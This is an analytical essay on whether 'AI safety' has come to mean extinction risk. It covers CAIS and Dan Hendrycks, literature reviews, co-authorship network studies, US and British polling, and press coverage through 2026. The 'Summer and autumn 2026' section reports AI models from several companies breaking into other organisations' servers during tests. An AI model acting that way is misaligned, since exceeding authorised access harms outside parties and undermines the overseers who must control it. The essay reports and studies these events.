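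If "safety" means preventing extinction, people who study discrimination have a weaker claim on AI safety funding. In 2023 Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson pointed out in a letter to *Science*, *AI safety on whose terms?*, that the big AI companies were investing in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a new taskforce on large AI models.

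*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* instead gives the work on extinction its own name, "existential safety". Its two authors openly left aside many other safety and social problems, but they expected to collaborate with people working on those problems because many principles of existential safety have present-day counterparts. Separate names would have let a robustness researcher contribute without appearing to join a cause, but Hendrycks used one name for both kinds of work.

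Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite Hendrycks's work on both sides of their argument. They use ImageNet-C as an ordinary example of robustness research, and they quote the 2021 definition of ML safety, with its emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks", as evidence that the field leans towards catastrophe. Their reading of "long-tail" as roughly "catastrophic" is a little unfair, since one of the paper's long-tail examples is a stop sign half hidden behind a branch, which could cause a fatal crash but not a civilisation-wide disaster. The paper's appendix on permanent catastrophes is better evidence for their claim.

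### What the papers are about

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed published AI safety research to see whether it was about extinction. They searched two large databases for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed references from 11 papers they considered highly influential. This gave 2,783 candidates. They discarded papers that showed no concern for making AI safe or that applied only to one narrow use, and kept 383.

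Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the 383 papers by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data. Others dealt with poor monitoring, badly specified systems, unsafe exploration and deliberate attacks. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports that only a very small fraction were explicitly about extinction, and that about two-thirds proposed or tested practical fixes. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh therefore see AI safety as the latest branch of safety engineering, after aviation, medicines and nuclear power. They think that equating it with extinction shuts out people who want safe AI but don't accept predictions of doom.

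Hendrycks co-wrote two of the review's 11 influential papers, ETHICS and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also chose two examples of research on noise and outliers by citation count, and both were his: the baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs and ImageNet-C. His work is some of the best evidence that safety research is about everyday reliability, but he also organised CAIS's Statement, the best-known warning about extinction, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite as an example of the framing they object to.

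That is a reason for caution about what the count can show. The review classifies papers by subject, and the baseline paper is about noise whatever its author hoped to achieve. A robustness researcher who went into AI to prevent extinction therefore looks the same in the review as one who wants better car cameras. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most unreviewed papers and all discussion on forums such as LessWrong, where much of the talk about extinction takes place. Their search was also broad. One of the 383 papers, from the *Journal of Process Control*, describes a statistical method for coping with outliers, and its authors may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers.

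The review also doesn't show that concern about extinction came late to AI safety. The three papers it cites as direct discussions of existential risk are all by Roman Yampolskiy, whose 2011 conference paper helped popularize the term "AI safety". Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes back further, to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might dominate people.

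Kasirzadeh defends the engineering view partly on practical grounds. She argues that societies may never agree on the probability of extinction, but they can agree that financial models should resist manipulation and that driverless cars should obey speed limits. The fight over SB 1047 partly supports her argument, because no amendment could satisfy academics who thought the catastrophe was imaginary. She also responds to the objection that today's fixes won't work on a superintelligence. Early aircraft inspections grew into strict modern standards through decades of learning from failure, she argues, and AI safety could develop the same way.

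People could learn from plane crashes because there were survivors to investigate them. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued in 2022 that extinction must not happen even once, so aviation's history won't reassure anyone who takes that danger seriously. The comparison with aviation is more persuasive for nearly everything else in the 383 papers.

### Who the researchers are

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined how this community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions.

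The paper begins with an imaginary student who wants to use her computer science degree ethically, joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and goes to work on language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads forum posts about making them safer. Hendrycks's career began in a similar way. CAIS, with its competitions, fellowships and job notices on the Effective Altruism Forum, resembles the institutions the paper describes. Even if Hendrycks was never an effective altruist, he and CAIS relied on many of the movement's institutions.

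Ahmed and colleagues show that money was important to this community, using the example of Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, which spent heavily on such causes in 2022 until his company collapsed. But researchers with the same funder don't always share a viewpoint. Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 programme supported Hendrycks's technical research and was also the main funder of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review.

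Ahmed and colleagues write that AI safety practitioners are generally interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events. This describes the people who gather on those forums well, but hardly describes the statisticians who publish in the *Journal of Process Control*. Their account and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's can both be right, because a fairly small, close-knit community and a large, loosely connected literature share the name "AI safety".

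CAIS tried to increase the overlap between ML safety and extinction-risk work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside universities, losing some of academia's strengths along with its faults. Hendrycks had instead written for academic conferences. In a hiring notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, Oliver Z gave CAIS's mission as "to promote safety and x-risk in the broader ML community". The centre hoped that most machine learning researchers would learn the arguments about risks from AI, and that a significant proportion would work on the relevant problems.

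### Measuring the divide

Roytburg and Miller studied how separately safety and ethics researchers work. They searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers.

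Two authors are one step apart if they have written a paper together, and two steps apart if they haven't but share a co-author. The table shows how many pairs of authors are within a given number of steps of each other.

| Pair of authors | Within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and safety | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Ethics and ethics | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
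| Safety and ethics | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

If the labels had been assigned at random, 21.5% of the safety and ethics pairs would have been within five steps, so there is a real gap. The gap is smaller than talk of a "schism" suggests. At five steps, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other, and slightly more than half of the 4,564 authors had worked on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people, since 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two fields pass through the best-connected 1% of authors. The figure is still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network.

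Roytburg and Miller's study can't show whether researchers treat ML safety and extinction risk as one field, because it groups the two together from the start. Its safety terms include "out-of-distribution" and "AI robustness" as well as "existential risk" and "shutdown problem". One source for those terms is CAIS's own textbook. Roytburg and Miller don't name individual researchers, so Hendrycks's position in the network is unknown. He could easily count as mixed, since "machine ethics", the usual name for the subject of his ETHICS tests, is on the ethics list. Splitting the safety terms into two lists and repeating the analysis would show whether people who study how models handle damaged images ever write papers with people who study extinction.

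Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared a different sample in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. For ethics, they took all 1,770 papers from the two main conferences on the subject. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they supplemented the 383 safety papers they already had with 1,397 from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including CAIS, MIRI, Anthropic and OpenAI. They screened the added papers by the same rules as before, so a CAIS paper counted only if it focused on AI safety.

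Working from titles and abstracts, they found that ethics researchers mostly study injustice and harm that is already happening, while safety researchers mostly try to anticipate the risks of more capable AI. Both groups worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Their earlier review had described safety quite differently, emphasising practical work on existing systems. In the new review, more than three-quarters of the safety papers came from organisations and researchers known for AI safety, and many were more recent. The change suggests that concern about future AI is much more common among people who identify with the field than in the wider literature on reliable machine learning.

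### CAIS's attempts to span the divide

The title of Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), includes both camps' names. CAIS lists a project of the same name among its active field-building work, as part of an effort to lower the barriers for newcomers. The book assumes no background in AI or philosophy. It opens with the catastrophic risks that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside had set out in 2023, then explains how AI works, how engineers manage hazards and why competition between companies or countries can lead to outcomes that none of them wanted.

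One chapter of the textbook covers machine ethics, including fairness, wellbeing and what to do when moral theories disagree. Most of this is moral philosophy, which helps decide what values an AI system should have. AI ethics researchers more often ask who built the system, who profits from it and who can refuse it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against "compartmentalised coexistence", in which both sides are included but nobody discusses how their concerns interact. The textbook partly avoids this by explaining how ordinary competition between firms could lead to both unemployment and loss of control. But it gives catastrophes much more attention than the ethics researchers' complaint that focusing on them distracts from present harms.

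The philosophy fellowship brought a group of academic philosophers to San Francisco for several months in 2023 to work on conceptual questions about AI risk. Some of the results did not support CAIS's effort to raise concern about that risk. Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein argued that year that language agents, AI systems built around a language model, reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. In July Kirk-Giannini and Harding published "AI's future worries us. So does AI's present" in the *Boston Globe*, and their 2025 paper criticises the narrow idea of safety that many people associate with CAIS. In the paper they thanked Lazar, who had publicly criticised the Statement on the day it appeared, for detailed comments.

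CAIS evidently did not choose fellows because they agreed with it, or did not require them to agree afterwards. But the fellowship mainly connected philosophy with research on catastrophic risk, and it offered much less to the sociologists and lawyers in the ethics camp.

### Robustness researchers on being grouped with the catastrophe-focused camp

No survey settles how ML safety researchers feel about their field being associated with extinction-risk work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say that the focus on existential risk particularly concerns people who build safe AI without believing in the extinction story, and that it has created a divisive and sometimes unhealthy atmosphere. They cite four sources for the concern: an essay co-written by Peter Norvig, who nonetheless signed the Statement; Roose's news report about the Statement; a comment from BCS, the British professional body for computing;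 and an article on public narratives about AI co-written by Kasirzadeh. None of these appears to be a study of what robustness researchers think.

Critics of the extinction argument may also seldom write for journals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) says that newspapers and opinion pages have sometimes covered such criticism at length, but that hardly any scholarly publications develop it rigorously.

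The clearest objection from within robustness research came from Thomas Dietterich, who was baffled by the Statement. Ian Goodfellow, Cihang Xie and Sharon Li signed it, so they evidently did not mind the connection between ML safety and extinction risk. Using CAIS's computing cluster is a much weaker sign of approval than signing, because a researcher who needs expensive chips has reason to accept them from almost any source.

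Some researchers who object to the talk of extinction still work under the name "AI safety". Deborah Raji, who had asked why a problem must threaten humanity's existence to matter, later co-wrote a paper revisiting *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Yoshua Bengio led, lists Raji, Dietterich and Arvind Narayanan among its authors, along with Mazeika of CAIS, Geoffrey Hinton and Florian Tramèr, a specialist in attacks on machine learning systems. Roytburg and Miller complain that the report concentrated on technical control and existential risk and largely neglected bias and fairness.

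## Does the public hear "AI safety" as "extinction risk", and is that CAIS's doing?

Researchers who use the phrase "AI safety" usually know that people disagree about what it covers. Most of the public has met it only in the news, often in a story about AI killing everyone. CAIS could easily have encouraged people to equate AI safety with extinction risk, since it has "AI Safety" in its name and published the best-known sentence about extinction from AI. But CAIS is responsible only if people worry about extinction, connect that worry with the phrase "AI safety", and CAIS is an important reason why. Polls provide a good deal of evidence about the worry but very little about whether people connect it with the phrase.

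### Fear of extinction in the polls

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. On 3 April 2023, eight weeks before CAIS published the Statement, 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46% (YouGov, 2023). That November, after the Statement and an international summit on AI safety in Britain, the total was 43% of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023).

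Concern then fell to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, a site for people who work in marketing. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June, and YouGov (2026) found 45% at the start of April 2026. These later surveys each had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of around four points. The dip in 2024 is therefore probably real, but the gap between 46% and 45% is within the margin of error, so Americans were about as worried about extinction before CAIS issued its warning as they were three years later.

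Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. This shows that people became warier of AI in general, but not that extinction was the reason.

Other pollsters have asked about extinction in different words and got very different answers. YouGov (2025) asked Americans to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list that included AI, nuclear war and climate change. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a poll on how likely AI was to cause extinction. A September 2026 Politico poll, reported in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), offered several grades of risk. Quinnipiac University's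 *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a British survey by YouGov used the softest wordings.

| Question, in brief | Who answered, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction? | 1,128 Americans, August 2025 | 16% chose it |
| Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 3,008 US voters, May–June 2026 | 27% said it was likely |
| How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 1,099 Americans, March–April 2026 | 45% concerned |
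| How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 2,064 Americans, September 2026 | 63% said moderate or greater |
| Could future AI systems potentially threaten human survival? | US adults, September 2026 | 73% concerned |
| Could AI eventually pose a threat to humanity? | 1,287 Britons, December 2025 | 75% concerned |

Many things could threaten human survival, so someone can be concerned in Quinnipiac's sense and still think extinction very unlikely. The 27% is probably the closest figure here to a forecast. Timing matters as well as wording, because Politico and Quinnipiac asked their questions in September 2026, when warnings from inside the AI companies were widely reported. In Politico's poll only 7% saw no risk, according to Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, and another 15% thought it minimal.

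There are signs that many people who answered online surveys about extinction risk from AI had never thought about the subject. In the poll that Jain reported, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought AI likely to cause extinction but left it out of their top two. In April 2026, YouGov found that 63% of Americans were very concerned about deepfakes (convincing fake video and audio), 54% about the loss of privacy and 45% about jobs. The lowest figure among the fifteen harms listed was 37%, for AI reinforcing social biases. Only 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race. This agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which headlines about catastrophe did not reduce worry about more immediate harms.

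### What people mean by "safety"

None of these polls measures what people think "AI safety" means. A pollster could test this directly and cheaply by describing a biased hiring program, a chatbot that gives bad medical advice and a superintelligence that escapes control, then asking which of the three an "AI safety" researcher works on.

Indirect evidence suggests that most people understand "AI safety" broadly. Quinnipiac University found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. But when it asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a similar result from the same month. Most supporters of safety standards therefore can't have been thinking mainly of AI escaping human control. They may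 still have been thinking of catastrophe, since "harm to humanity" could mean a terrorist with an engineered virus as well as a deepfake.

When people talk about AI in their own words, they rarely echo the Statement's warning about extinction. YouGov had an AI program ask more than 1,100 Americans what they would tell the heads of the largest AI companies, and they wanted AI kept safe, transparent and under human control. In similar interviews in Britain, YouGov found that 32% brought up misuse, such as fraud, scams and deepfakes, and 26% brought up ethics, fairness and social impact. The Americans volunteered to chat with the program, so they don't represent the country, but they were free to bring up extinction and apparently talked about other concerns.

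Even around the time of the Statement, only a minority of Britons thought first of an apocalypse when AI came up. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), published about a week after CAIS released the Statement, reports that 17% did, while 52% thought first of everyday matters such as AI's effect on jobs.

Journalists seem more willing to use the phrase in the narrow sense. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) is about Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (February 2026) links safety research with bioterrorism.

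An Associated Press explainer on Boston 25 News mentions "two former Anthropic safety researchers" who thought the existential threats from AI were getting too little attention. One of them was presumably Coxon, but according to SiliconANGLE he worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Pretraining makes models more capable, and hardly anyone in the field would call it safety work. If the Associated Press did mean Coxon, it called him a safety researcher because he had warned about extinction.

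Three news stories are too few to establish a pattern, and other examples point the other way. IT Brew called CAIS an "AI safety org" in a headline about AI models that cheat. In 2024 reporters regularly called SB 1047 an "AI safety bill", and it covered expensive cyberattacks as well as mass casualties. A researcher could settle the question by sorting several years of newspaper articles according to the kind of risk each discusses, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did for research papers.

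### Two institutes drop the word

Governments have had to judge what "AI safety" suggests to voters, or at least to their own supporters. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and both removed "safety" from the name in 2025.

In February Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. A few days earlier, at an AI summit in Paris, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

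In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had long used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The new centre would help American companies innovate and resist burdensome foreign rules, but it would also keep examining what his department called demonstrable risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

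When Kyle and Lutnick renamed the two institutes, they kept weapons capable of mass killing among the risks the institutes work on. They would probably have dropped such extreme dangers if they had thought "safety" sounded like science fiction about extinction. Kyle gave up bias, a central concern of the AI ethics camp, and Lutnick attacked censorship and regulation, so to both of them "safety" apparently suggested left-wing politics or red tape. Politicians don't always give their real reasons, and a government that wants AI companies to invest may avoid any word that sounds cautious. Still, the renamings are evidence that not everyone in power had come to hear "AI safety" as CAIS's warning.

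### The Overton window

In its review of 2023, the Center for AI Safety wrote that the Statement had placed extinction risk "firmly within the Overton window", meaning the range of opinions people can voice without losing respectability. The flat YouGov series doesn't refute this, because the claim was about what a minister or a professor could say publicly, and nobody risks embarrassment by answering an anonymous survey.

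The reception of AI extinction risk at White House press briefings did change between March and June 2023. On 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, about Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed. Two months later, another reporter asked her about the Statement. She gave a bland answer, but treated it as an ordinary policy question.

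AI burst onto the national stage when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to the Reuters report *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* in The Straits Times. CAIS was a few months old and played no part in the release. Without ChatGPT, very few newspapers would probably have been interested in a sentence about extinction from AI.

The pause letter followed on 22 March 2023 and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. YouGov surveyed 20,810 Americans twelve days later, so some of the 46% may have been reacting to the letter, and some may have been remembering films.

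Hinton's departure from Google at the beginning of May mattered because he had helped invent the technology, had no company to promote, and said he was frightened of it. He made that decision himself, and reporters would have covered it even if CAIS had never existed. Later in May, before the Statement appeared, Sunak discussed existential threats with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and his office said so publicly.

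So extinction risk was already becoming a more acceptable topic when CAIS published the Statement on 30 May. Another group might have published something similar. Krueger had proposed the single sentence, and the Future of Life Institute had the contacts and experience to collect signatures. But the institute had just asked the companies to stop work for six months, and their chief executives probably wouldn't have signed anything else from it so soon. CAIS got Altman, Hassabis and Amodei to sign alongside Hinton and Bengio, and the text was short enough for von der Leyen to read out in full. Worried professors could already point to Hinton. After 30 May they could also say that the heads of the companies agreed with them, which made the worry much harder to dismiss as cranky.

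The summit at Bletchley Park that November is the hardest case. Sunak announced it on 7 June, eight days after the Statement, and CAIS advised on its scientific programme. The Statement may well have influenced the timing or the emphasis. But the British government had already announced its taskforce on large AI models in April, and Sunak had his own reason to hold a summit, since he wanted Britain to lead in AI regulation. He called it the AI Safety Summit and devoted it mainly to the dangers of the most advanced models. If people in politics did start to associate "AI safety" with catastrophe, the British government probably did more to cause it than CAIS, a small nonprofit, because the government used the phrase for a summit of 28 countries and then for a public institute.

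British polls from that year show the rise but not how much each event contributed to it. Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% just after the Statement, and AI was the only cause to gain over those last fifteen months. YouGov mentioned both ChatGPT and CAIS when it explained the increase, but any of the events from ChatGPT to the Statement could have contributed. Nuclear war was still far ahead at 55%.

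"Firmly" was too strong a word. Concern in YouGov's American series was lowest the following year, and by early 2025 Vance evidently thought distancing himself from the whole subject was good politics. As late as September 2026, the Los Angeles Times columnist Anita Chabria wrote in *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* of legislators who "until now have largely sidestepped" regulating AI. Most politicians still didn't mention extinction, even though it had become respectable to do so.

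### Summer and autumn 2026

That changed in a few weeks, because of what AI systems did and what people inside the AI companies said. In July OpenAI disclosed that during a test its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About a week later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into other organisations, and Meta reported a similar case in early August.

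On 8 September Coxon announced his resignation on X. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who was still working on safety at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Four days later Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk soon agreed in general terms.

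The break-ins would have happened without CAIS, because they came from the companies' own models and testing mistakes. Amodei signed the Statement, but Anthropic is older than CAIS. Coxon complained that companies were racing each other towards AI that improves itself. Hendrycks had been writing about races since 2021, but so had many others, and Coxon could see the race for himself after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. CAIS may have helped indirectly, by making it less strange in 2023 for an AI researcher to say such a thing in public. That effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

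The difference in reach is easier to see. Coxon's post passed 150 million views, according to the Los Angeles Times. At the end of 2023, the two newsletters of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had a little over 7,500 subscribers. One person can account for several views, and CAIS reached many more readers through the press than through its newsletters, but none of its own campaigns before October 2026 had come close to the post's reach. CAIS seems to have agreed, since it headlined the 15 September issue of its *AI Safety Newsletter* "Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye".

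If the Overton window moved firmly at any point, it was when politicians who agree on little else took up the subject. On the day that newsletter came out, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined a forum in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*). Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman and Trump supporter, asked for a special session of Congress on AI.

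Public opinion of AI changed little despite the news coverage. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 69% of Americans had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown, and 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing. The share who believed AI was having a negative effect on society was 39%, up from 36% in August, but with 1,277 respondents that rise could be chance.

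Fear of AI grew mostly on the left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

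Pew Research Center found the same division on its milder question, and its latest survey, in June, came before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins. Between 2023 and June 2026, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans. The Statement, the break-ins and Coxon's post were equally available to both parties, so they don't explain why opinion split. Party loyalty probably does, since Trump has been playing down the need to restrain AI and many Americans judge a new subject by whether they like the politician talking about it.

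All these polls came too early to pick up CAIS's largest efforts to reach the public. Team Human began on 3 October, three days after Quinnipiac released its results, and *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared in mid-November. CAIS has certainly wanted to influence how people think about the subject. A job advertisement in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from earlier in 2026, was for an editor to help "shape how the world understands this fast-moving field". That aim is normal for an organisation that publishes a newsletter, and it is poor evidence that CAIS has succeeded.

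### How reporters describe CAIS and Hendrycks

CAIS's most lasting contribution to news coverage is the Statement itself. The Associated Press explainer on Boston 25 News quoted it more than three years later to show that the fear of extinction was not new. The quotation leaves out the words "other societal-scale risks such as", which puts AI directly beside pandemics and nuclear war. The explainer describes CAIS only as a nonprofit. A reader who knew nothing else about CAIS would learn that an organisation named after AI safety had warned about extinction. This is probably the most common way CAIS has affected what people understand "AI safety" to mean.

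VentureBeat called Hendrycks a "doomer advisor" in a 2023 headline, Fortune called him Musk's "safety whisperer" in 2024, and the moderator at the DealBook Summit in November 2026 introduced him as a former safety adviser to AI companies. IT Brew covered CAIS that year as a research group. None of these descriptions mention the robustness papers for which specialists first knew Hendrycks.

Reporters often went to MIRI for the argument that AI might kill everyone. The Los Angeles Times column quotes Yudkowsky, who invented the name "Coxon Day", and his colleague Rob Bensinger. In November TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, used MIRI's Aaron Scher to present the case for worry and LeCun to present the case against. Neither piece mentions CAIS, although Yudkowsky had signed its Statement.
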